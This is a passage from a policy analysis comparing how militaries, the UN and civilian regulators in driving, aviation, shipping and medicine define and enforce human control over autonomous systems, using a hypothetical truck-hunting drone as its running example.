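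The memo tasks the command with rapidly building affordable uncrewed systems in large numbers. None of the milestones Vincent reports concerns the rules for approving autonomous weapons. A single headquarters could make training more consistent and help units learn from each other's mistakes. But it will be under pressure to deliver weapons quickly, so the people who approve those weapons should not depend on it for their evidence.

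### The Senate committee's draft law

Five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Its provisions on autonomy mostly follow a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee largely endorses the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

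The draft would write the directive's existing review process into law. The department can now weaken or remove the senior reviews by issuing a new directive, but it could not abolish them by itself if Congress made them law. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds more specific requirements.

| Subject | The 2023 directive | The committee's June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
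| Supervision | Compulsory only for some exemptions | Systems must allow human operators to supervise them |
| Stopping | Operators need clear procedures for switching functions off | Systems need a method of intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control |
| Records | Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data sources | Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection |
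| Mistakes | Each weapon needs monitoring after fielding | A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific rule | AI and autonomous systems may not make a decision to launch or detonate one |

The airfield's gun could probably meet these requirements, because it has an operator, a stop command and a crew who can aim by hand. The truck-hunting drone is a harder case, because nobody can supervise it or take control while it is out of contact. The drone might comply if "allow" means only that it must have a radio link that works at shorter range. If the draft requires supervision during every attack, the drone could not operate as planned. Congress should specify which meaning it intends in the text, because otherwise the Pentagon will probably decide.

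Targeting records would help investigators if they contained the right information. For the truck-hunting drone, that would include the camera images, the objects the software assessed, its confidence in each and the limits in force at the time. "Logic" is harder to record if a neural network recognises the trucks, because the calculation may not correspond to any reason a person could check. The drone also destroys itself when it attacks, so it would have to send the record before impact.

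A repository of incidents, much like the database Deveraux proposes, would let units learn from one another. Near misses are especially valuable because they reveal faults before anyone is hurt. The draft also sets testing criteria and assigns the Pentagon's operational test office to check performance under realistic conditions, though the department has proposed cutting that office's budget.

The nuclear ban covers any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It doesn't cover the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. An AI system could still influence a launch by recommending what to hit, even if a person made the final decision. The ban is still worth having because it rules out the most dangerous form of delegation and is easy to state.

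The June text is a committee draft. The Senate and the House must agree on one version, which must then become law, so any of these provisions could change or disappear before they bind the Pentagon. Even if Congress adopted all of them, approval of the truck-hunting drone would depend on how the final text defined supervision and whether the reviewing officials were willing to reject the drone.

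## British, Australian, NATO and United Nations definitions of human control

American officials would judge the truck-hunting drone by whether it allows "appropriate levels of human judgment". A British, Australian or NATO commander seeking the same drone would face different wording. The wording is similar, though, and every government that uses it accepts the law of war, so the differences matter only where they would change a decision.

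### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

Britain opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", according to the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI. "Involvement" is broader than control, since it includes the engineer who gives a drone a timer and the tester who rejects a faulty version. "Context-appropriate" means that the right amount depends on the weapon, the place and the mission. The ministry also calls for a clear account of how people control each system and where that control ends.

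Joint Service Publication 936 contains the British Ministry of Defence's rules on AI for its own staff. According to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, version 1.1 of November 2024 sets the standard of "appropriate human oversight". The publication requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for whether their AI follows the ministry's ethical principles. A drone project would therefore have a named senior person above the engineers and the crew, which makes it harder to blame only the operator. But that officer may oversee many projects, so somebody closer to the drone still has to check that its limits work.

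### From design to review

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory work out what human involvement could mean at each stage of a lifecycle from a NATO research group. The ministry sponsored their work, but they stress that it isn't policy. The right-hand column below applies the lifecycle to the truck-hunting drone.

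| Stage | What people do | Truck-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|
| Law, policy and doctrine | Politicians and military leaders decide which uses to allow | They forbid searches of towns |
| Design | Engineers divide the tasks and decide what users can see and change | They let the commander set the area, the time and the target type |
| Testing | Testers and lawyers check human control as well as the machine, in every intended use | Trial crews predict what the drone will do, and testers compare |
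| Training and planning | Crews learn the system's limits, and the commander sets constraints for this mission | The commander studies the roads, chooses the square and authorises the launch |
| Use | Operators watch and intervene, or rely on limits that people set beforehand | The limits do most of the work, because the drone is out of contact |
| Review | The unit checks whether people really had control, and reports any loss of it | Analysts compare the truck the drone hit with the one the commander expected |

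Boardman and McNeish use six dimensions from an earlier NATO team to judge how much control a person has, and all six are matters of degree. The person needs a free choice among the possible actions, the means to change what the system does, and time to decide. The person also has to understand the situation and the system, and be able to predict what the system will do.

The NATO group turned these dimensions into sample requirements with placeholders. A system must provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act, and the project team replaces the bracketed words with something it can test. For the airfield's gun, the team might write "20 seconds for each shot" and measure whether crews decide well in that time. Another requirement covers how the situation is likely to change while the system acts without supervision.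 The drone's commander would need to know who is likely to use the roads over the next hour, as well as who is on them now.

This is the most practical part of the British work, because an engineer can build to a number and a tester can check it. But neither the policy wording nor the sample requirements set a minimum, so a team under pressure could write "5 seconds" and still claim that the involvement was appropriate. Boardman and McNeish call this danger "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has too little time, understanding or power to affect the result.

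Boardman and McNeish also warn that people can control each system separately and still lose control of the whole. If several drones share what they see, one that mistakes a farm truck for a target could send the others after it, even though every commander set sensible limits. As conditions change, people may also need to reassess the right level of control during an operation, which Boardman and McNeish expect to be difficult.

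IEEE SA's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024) covers the same span of a system's life. It comes from the standards body of the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, and grew out of the association's earlier work on ethical design and autonomous weapons. The framework is organised around human decisions and is meant to help people identify the technical considerations behind each legal requirement, inform ethical discussion, and determine who is responsible at each point. For the drone, one such decision would be which pictures of trucks to train it on. A poor set could leave it unable to tell military trucks from civilian ones long before any commander saw it. The framework is a white paper rather than a technical standard, so a manufacturer can't show compliance with it.

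### NATO and Australia

NATO adopted its principles for military AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility. Another principle, governability, covers people's ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's members buy most of their own weapons and carry out their own legal reviews, so the principles serve mainly as a shared minimum, and a British drone would still go through British procedures.

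Australia's defence department issued its AI policy in March 2026. The policy requires any use of AI to be lawful, follow a set of values-based principles, and have controls in proportion to the risk. It also repeats Australia's duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions to review whether the law would forbid the use of each new weapon. It has no equivalent of the British phrase that a commander could apply to a single strike. The department is still reviewing the more detailed doctrine.

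The article in The Cove shows the practical effect with a scenario. At 2.47 a.m., an ally's software recommends a target to an Australian commander with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. No published procedure specifies whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, so the commander has to ask. The article argues that, in practice, Australians use whichever standard the ally has built into the software.

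It proposes procedures that units could try before the doctrine is ready. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and any warning about the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. Riskier strikes would need a second person's approval, and the unit would review each AI-derived strike afterwards. The legal officer would ask five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.

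That question directly addresses automation bias, but five questions in 30 seconds leave only six seconds to ask and answer each one. The checks would be more realistic if the unit did most of them while building the target list and used the last 90 seconds only to look for changes. The article reports no trial of any of these procedures.

Journalists reported in 2024 that Israeli officers approved targets in Gaza from a system called Lavender after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military rejected the reporting and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. The facts remain in dispute. An army that records how its officers checked each recommendation can answer such an accusation with evidence and find out whether the checks have become a formality.

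### When the drone loses contact

Suppose a later version of the truck-hunting drone has a radio link, so an operator can watch its camera and call off an attack. Twelve minutes into the search, jamming cuts the link. The drone then finds a truck that has a launch rail and is inside the drone's square, and the timer hasn't run out.

Boardman and McNeish accept that limits set beforehand must sometimes replace live supervision. None of the three wordings refers to a lost link, so the table gives the most likely reading of each.

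| Situation | Britain | NATO | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody lives in the square, and the tests and the plan covered a lost link | May attack | May attack | May attack, if the legal review covered this use |
| Farmers use the roads, and the plan relied on the operator to spare them | Must abort | Must abort | Must abort |
| The square is empty, but an ally supplied the drone and the commander's own country never tested it | Doubtful without the ally's test records | Up to the member state | Possible after an Australian legal review |

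Without the link, every safeguard the commander relied on still works in the empty square, but the main one is gone on the farm roads. The law of war requires attackers to take precautions to spare civilians, so all three countries or organisations would reach the same answer even without an AI policy.

The wording could matter for the borrowed drone. "Throughout their lifecycle" gives a British official a reason to ask who designed and tested the drone, even if the mission looks safe. But the phrase doesn't specify whose involvement counts, so the official might accept the ally's engineers and test reports. Australia's legal review is narrower and covers whether the weapon would be lawful. According to The Cove, lawyers still debate whether updating the AI model behind a targeting tool requires a new review. For the drone it probably should, because a retrained model may recognise different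 trucks.

### The United Nations draft

Under national policies, each government decides what human control is appropriate. States have spent years discussing a common rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block one.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the group, which met formally for 30 days over three years. The part of his draft on human control changed repeatedly. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the 2024 version, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticises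 the December 2025 version. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) goes through the July 2026 draft paragraph by paragraph. The source for the last-minute cuts in September is a Washington Post investigation, which Tan Jingjing (2026) summarised for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

| Version | Position on human control |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Banned the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement |
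| December 2025 | Required such judgement and control, but had no explicit ban on weapons that lack it |
| July 2026 | Required human judgement and control, with four measures for putting it into practice, and required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
| Adopted 4 September 2026 | Kept a requirement for control and human judgement, but dropped the demands that systems work predictably and reliably and that people review AI-identified targets before a strike |

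A ban makes a weapon itself unlawful if people can't control it. Changing the ban to a requirement lets a government keep the weapon and argue that its training, planning or limits provide enough control.

A strict reading of the clause on reviewing targets would have ruled out the truck-hunting drone, because nobody looks at the particular truck before the drone attacks. Without the clause, the commander's choice of square and target type may again be enough to count as human control.

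There was also a dispute about whether the law already requires human control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains that the chair moved the clause on human control from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. An existing requirement would bind every army today, while a new one would bind nobody until states accepted it. When the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript.

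According to Tan's summary, the cuts came on the last day, in a closed session without cameras or civil society observers. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, though it still called the result a solid basis. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concludes that the report falls short of the progress states had made but is enough to start negotiations.

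### What the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that goes further than any of these drafts. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those designed or used to target people directly (ICRC, 2026). For all others, it would limit the targets, the duration, area and scale of use, and use where civilians are present. People would have to be able to supervise these weapons and intervene in time, and the weapons would have to destroy or disable themselves where necessary.

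Britain, NATO and Australia would probably let the drone over the empty square attack after losing contact. The ICRC's rules would probably make it disarm, though "where necessary" leaves some room for argument. In its working paper, the ICRC also repeats its call to allow only targets that are military by nature. A civilian bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target during the journey, but it may have returned to civilian use by the time a weapon strikes. A purpose-built launch truck would meet the ICRC's standard, but a farm truck with a rail bolted to it would not.

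The proposed ban on targeting people rests on a similar worry. Soldiers can be wounded or try to surrender, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon wouldn't risk attacking them unlawfully. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. The surrender problem remains even in a narrow use that a military planner might object to banning, such as guarding a fenced strip at the front where only attackers go, because an attacker could surrender inside the strip.

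### The states that consider existing law sufficient

Russia made the fullest case against new binding rules in September, at the meeting that prepared the Review Conference. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that the law of war already applies fully to weapons with AI. He accepted that human control helps ensure compliance, but wanted each state to choose the form of control. He saw no convincing reason for preventive bans and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The United States also opposes new binding rules and prefers voluntary norms. Türkiye goes further and rejects the experts' work even as a step towards a binding instrument.

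The Russian delegate is right that no legal vacuum exists. A commander who sends a drone into a crowded town breaks existing law whether or not a new treaty covers drones. But the ICRC pointed out in a submission to the UN Secretary-General that governments disagree about what existing rules require of autonomous weapons. Supporters of new rules also argue that the law places duties on states and people rather than machines, which may leave a gap in accountability, in den Bosch told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint. Even if existing law is enough in principle, a common text could settle whether a commander may rely on limits alone once the link fails.

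The objection to preventive bans is weaker still, because the same convention already includes one. In 1995 its members banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies used them widely. That ban was easier to agree on than a ban on autonomous weapons, which have many uses and are already wanted by several powerful armies, because blinding lasers had a single purpose and few defenders.

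### The decision of 21 November 2026

Support for a treaty had grown by the time the Review Conference met in Geneva. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that accepted the experts' work as a basis for negotiations. A year earlier, 42 states, not including Australia, had joined a Brazilian statement to that effect. During the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots raised its count to 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Britain and China had both welcomed the experts' report at the preparatory meeting and wanted the work to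 continue, but neither called for a binding treaty there.

Løvold (2026), who wanted a treaty, recounts the final hours in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its key words were all in brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. Supporters of a treaty then gave way step by step. The "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

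The parties agreed that the expert group will develop an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. Only afterwards will they decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks and argued that the consensus rule made an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty impossible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

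Whether the group's mandate is to "elaborate" or "negotiate" an instrument may matter less than the voting rule. A group that is "elaborating" an instrument can still write a strong text, and the governments that want one now have two more years of meetings to draft it. But Russia or the United States could block both that text and any later decision to make it binding. A mandate to negotiate would have committed them politically to a treaty, though it wouldn't have removed either veto.

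Løvold concludes that states serious about the issue will have to work outside the CCW. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines, signing a separate treaty in 1997 after CCW talks had produced only restrictions. Such a treaty needs no consent from the states that oppose it, so its supporters could include the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants. However, it would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the mine treaty.

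## Frameworks in road transport, aviation, shipping and medicine

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations body approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. The approval came five months before separate UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended without a treaty. Agreement on driving was probably easier because all governments want to prevent collisions and manufacturers benefit from a single set of rules. Civilian regulators have settled many details that military policies leave to the commander, although some civilian rules are voluntary or not yet in force. The fields can be compared by who holds control, what triggers a handover, what the fallback state is, and who approves the system.

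### Cars and the six levels

Carmakers and regulators describe automation with a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level | What the system does | Who takes over if it can't continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | The driver is driving throughout |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver, who watches the road constantly |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who watches the road constantly |
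| 3 | Does all the driving within its design domain | A "fallback-ready user", who need not watch the road but must respond |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its design domain | The system itself |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | The system itself |

The operational design domain, or design domain, is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, for example motorways in dry weather below 95 km/h. The level doesn't indicate how wide the domain is. A taxi can be Level 4 even if it works only in a few districts of one city. The level also applies to a feature, not the whole car, so the same car may offer Level 3 on the motorway and Level 2 on other roads. A driver who loses track of the change may stop watching the road when the car still needs supervision.

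SAE uses the term "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5, as Hogan Lovells' *The Road to Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) explains. Level 3 is awkward because the system does all the driving but depends on a person as its fallback. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, that person must respond in time to a request to take over and must also act if the vehicle itself fails. Someone answering emails therefore has to notice a burst tyre even if no request comes. The person then decides whether and how to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means a stop in a safe place. At Level 4, the system has to reach that condition without help.

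### Ten seconds to take over

The United Nations put a number on the handover in Regulation 157, in force since January 2021. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first up to 60 km/h and since January 2023 up to 130 km/h. The car must keep checking that the driver is available, using at least two signs, such as eye movements or a touch on the controls, from the previous 30 seconds. When the system needs the driver, it follows a fixed sequence:

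1. It issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand.
2. Within four seconds, it makes the request more insistent.
3. If the driver still hasn't responded, it begins a stopping manoeuvre, ten seconds after the request at the earliest. After a severe failure it may begin at once.
4. It switches on the hazard lights and slows down, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

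At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds and then needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². If the end of the system's stretch of motorway is known in advance, the system must therefore request that the driver take over at least 524 metres before that point, so that the car can stop in time if nobody responds.

The driver may not be ready after ten seconds. Some studies suggest that about seven seconds can be enough, but a driver who is distracted or faces a complicated scene may need longer. A handover is also too slow for a danger that appears two seconds ahead, so even a Level 3 car needs to handle emergencies by braking or swerving without its fallback user.

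### The new United Nations rules

The rules of June 2026 go beyond motorway lane-keeping. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted them in two versions because countries belong to two vehicle agreements. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept one another's approvals. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that officials expect it to enter into force in January 2027. The other version, a global technical regulation, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. Each country has to bring it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, a country may adopt all or part of the text, or explain in writing why it can't.

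*The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, describes the main requirements of the new UN rules for automated driving systems. A system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its design domain. The rules separate features that need a fallback user from those that don't. A feature that needs one must check that the user is ready before it hands over control. If the user is absent or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state (a "mitigated risk condition" in the rules). The car also records data around safety-related events.

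In April 2026 SAE objected to draft guidance suggesting that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard for the final stop. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that, after leaving the design domain, features with or without a fallback user should aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules. SAE has the better argument, since a car with nobody to move it needs a good stopping place even more than one with a driver aboard. Hundreds of cars may still cause problems by stopping where one could stop safely, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

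The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits systems that differ widely in design and meet situations no test track can reproduce. However, a safety case is harder to check than a ten-second rule, which needs only a stopwatch, and its reliability depends on the official who examines it. If one country's examiners are lenient, the 1958 agreement extends their approvals to the other countries in it. Monitoring should expose some bad approvals, but only after the cars are on public roads.

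The European Union has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation is in force in a version consolidated on 24 March 2026.

### Who is the driver in Britain?

Technical rules leave open who breaks the law when a driverless car speeds. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 answers with three legal roles:

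- The **authorised self-driving entity**, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the car drives itself.
- The **user-in-charge** sits in the car, in a position to drive, and must take over on request.
- A **licensed operator** oversees journeys that have no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxi rides.

The government authorises each type of vehicle. The Act followed from a joint report by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, which concluded that a person in a self-driving car should not have to monitor it. The commissions wanted takeover requests to use a clear signal that reaches more than one sense and to give the person enough time to understand the situation.

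*Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), the first part of the Act, defines a transition demand as a demand that the user-in-charge take control by the end of a "transition period". It doesn't specify the length of this period in seconds. Ministers must set requirements meant to make the period long enough for the user to prepare and take control, and to ensure that the car responds safely if the user doesn't.

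While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for how it drives. That protection ends when the transition period for taking back control ends, whether or not the user has taken the wheel. This is fairer than blaming whoever sits nearest the controls, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But much depends on whether the period was long enough for that user in that traffic, and a court may have to decide this after a crash.

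Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on detailed regulations, which the government planned to complete in the second half of 2027. The government also announced that companies could pilot driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

### Aircraft: from assistance to automation

An aircraft can't pull over to a safe stop as a car can, so aviation relies on trained people instead. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by its relationship with those people. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

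| Level | EASA's description | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Software that sorts maintenance records |
| 1 | Assists a person's analysis or decisions | A program that suggests airports for a diversion |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A program that changes the route while the crew watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A cargo drone with a distant supervisor, or none |

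Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes Level 1A as assistance and Level 1B as "cognitive assistance" with decisions. Level 2 includes cooperation, in which the AI carries out tasks people assign to it, and collaboration, in which the person and the AI work towards a shared goal and can change who does what. Cooperation roughly corresponds to supervision, and collaboration to teaming.

The scale gives little detail about handover. A Level 2 system works under human oversight, but two such systems could give the crew very different amounts of warning before they stopped working. A designer would still need to specify what the crew sees, how long they have to take over and what the aircraft does in the meantime.

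EASA has not yet finished its AI rules. Its second concept paper, from March 2024, gives guidance on Levels 1 and 2, including "learning assurance", a way of checking the data and training behind a machine-learning system. Aviation normally traces software back to written requirements, but the individual learned weights of a neural network don't correspond to individual requirements. A proposed third paper adds Level 3, in which the person may be remote or absent.

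EASA has also begun turning the guidance into rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency's first proposal, 2025-07, covers Levels 1 and 2, and that a second, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Until such rules take effect, an AI system on board must meet existing certification requirements. EASA approves the design of large aircraft in Europe, and aviation authorities separately license crews and airlines.

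### One pilot at the controls

The usual fallback for an airliner's autopilot is two pilots. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to take over when flying by hand was hardest, at night and with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard. A second pilot was in the cockpit, and the captain returned from his rest about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recovered control.

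Manufacturers have explored leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. A research project for EASA reported in 2025 that, with present cockpits, it could not sufficiently show that this would be as safe as flying with two. The aircraft would have to detect if the pilot at the controls fell ill or asleep. Nobody would be there to catch that pilot's mistakes, and the resting pilot might be groggy when woken. Toilet breaks are also a problem. EASA turned to studying "smarter" cockpits that might solve some of these problems. The finding doesn't rule out single-pilot cruising for good, but its supporters would have to show that the new technology makes it safe enough.

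Some small aircraft already have an automatic fallback for when the pilot can't fly. Garmin's Autoland, which the US Federal Aviation Administration first certified in 2020, can choose an airport, warn air traffic control, land and stop. In December 2025 it landed a twin-engine aircraft in Colorado after the cabin lost pressure. According to the aircraft's operator, the two pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system engaged. Autoland reduces the harm if a pilot is incapacitated, but it doesn't replace a second pilot's judgment during the rest of the flight. Using such a system on an airliner with hundreds of passengers would also require much stronger evidence that it works.

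### Ships: one master and a written envelope

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. The code applies to cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, but not to warships. It comes closer than the road or aviation rules to a complete collaboration framework because it covers the ship, the people on board and the people who control it from land.

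A human master must be responsible for the ship at all times, even when software steers it. The master can work from a remote operations centre on land, but must be aboard if anyone else is. A ship can have several masters during a voyage, though only one at a time. Software may draw up the voyage plan, but it can't use or change the plan without the master's approval.

The code separates the limits of the whole ship from those of its parts. The ship's "Operational Envelope" describes where it may sail, in what weather and traffic, with what communications, and which tasks are done by people and which by machines. Each system also has its own operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to work in. A camera that can't see through fog is outside its domain when fog sets in, but the ship may still be within its Operational Envelope if radar and the crew can do the camera's job.

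Suppose a crewless coastal freighter sails under control from land, with a satellite link and a mobile-phone link.

| Event | The ship's condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The satellite link fails, but the mobile link is sufficient | Degraded state, still within the envelope | The operators receive an alert and the voyage continues |
| Both links fail, and the envelope requires one | Fallback state | The ship follows its prepared response, for example holding position in clear water |
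| The engine then fails and the ship drifts towards rocks | Beyond the fallback state | A contingency plan starts, for example dropping anchor and calling a tug |

Designers must assess each fallback state for risk and be able to test the response. If the risks require it, several independent fallback states should be available at once. The ship must notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state, and its anchor must work automatically or by remote control. These layers are a strength because the second failure in an accident often removes the protection against the first. However, a later clause inconsistently uses "fallback state" for a system that continues at reduced performance, which elsewhere would be a degraded state. A designer and an inspector could therefore disagree about whether the ship has left its envelope.

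Operators must be able to override the navigation system immediately, using a simple control independent of it. During a transfer between control stations, only one location may have control, and both the ship and the centre must show which one. The same rule would help at the airfield when the crew takes control of the gun back from the machine. The code also discourages multiple alerts for the same situation, so that a single fault doesn't fill the screen with alarms.

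The code is less convincing about operators. Under the code, operators should have "ample time" to understand the situation before they take control, but they should also always be prepared to take over without risk to the outcome. No operator can guarantee that, especially one who looks after several ships. The code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. It requires a staffing document for each ship and a master plan for a centre that operates several, and it suggests that officials may need to review an approval if a centre adds a second ship. Such a review is sensible if it assumes that several ships may need help at once.

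The ship's flag state, the country that registers it, approves the design in stages, from early plans through simulation and full-scale tests to final approval. The ship needs a safety certificate, and the remote centre needs one for every ship it operates. A major software change can require a new inspection, and records of operations must be kept for at least 30 days.

IMO's code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument, according to the organisation's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Its safety committee was due to start work in December 2026 on a trial phase to gather experience. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. In *IMO's autonomous ship code*, Shipping Australia argues that the trial phase should be a stress test and not just a reporting exercise, because nobody has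 yet tested how the code performs in the real world.

### An insulin pump that returns control

A closed-loop medical device measures something in the patient's body and adjusts the treatment in response. The MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, was the first of its kind approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in 2016. Every five minutes, a sensor under the skin measures the glucose level, and the pump adjusts its background dose of insulin towards a target of 120 milligrams per decilitre. Engineers call the system a "hybrid" closed loop because the patient still enters the carbohydrates in each meal and confirms the extra dose.

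No doctor watches in real time. The patient is both the operator and the person at risk, and is asleep for about a third of the day. Several conditions make the pump leave its normal automatic mode:

- It loses the sensor's readings or can't trust them.
- It has delivered its maximum automatic dose for four hours, or its minimum for two and a half.
- Glucose stays very high for too long.

In the first two cases, the pump sounds an alert and gives a steady dose, regardless of current readings, for up to 90 minutes. If the patient doesn't fix the problem, for instance by testing a drop of blood with a meter, the pump returns to manual mode and delivers the background doses that the patient and doctor programmed. Very high glucose can switch the pump to manual mode directly.

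A modest, steady dose of insulin limits two dangers while the patient wakes up and investigates. If the pump stopped altogether, a person with type 1 diabetes could become dangerously ill within hours, while a large dose based on a false reading could cause unconsciousness overnight. The safety of the steady dose depends on how well the earlier settings fit the patient, so someone has to keep them up to date even if the pump seldom uses them.

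In the trial that supported approval, 124 people used the pump at home for three months. None had severe low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis, the main danger of too little insulin. The share of time their blood sugar was in the target range rose from about 67 to 72 percent. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the automation.

Laurel Messer and colleagues followed 92 young people who started on the insulin pump, and about 30 percent had stopped using its automatic mode within six months. They complained of alarms, sensor calibration and the amount of work the system required. Even when every handover is justified, people may abandon the automation if handovers happen too often. Newer pumps leave automatic mode less often, which probably helps as much as a better dosing formula.

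The FDA finalised guidance on closed-loop devices in September 2023. It covers fallback modes and warns about over-reliance, loss of awareness and fading skills. The guidance isn't binding, but the agency can keep a device off the market if the evidence is inadequate. In the European Union, closed-loop treatment devices belong to the highest risk class, and an independent body has to assess them before sale.

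### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies across many fields, unlike the rules described so far, which each cover one. Its Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must fit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it to implement.

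As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

A related article requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover most of the conditions for effective intervention. The last item in the list amounts to a fallback state.

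Article 14 doesn't generally require a human in the loop. It would allow a hiring program to reject applicants automatically as long as someone could oversee and reverse its decisions, although other laws may forbid this. The main exception is software that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border authorities where two checks would be disproportionate.

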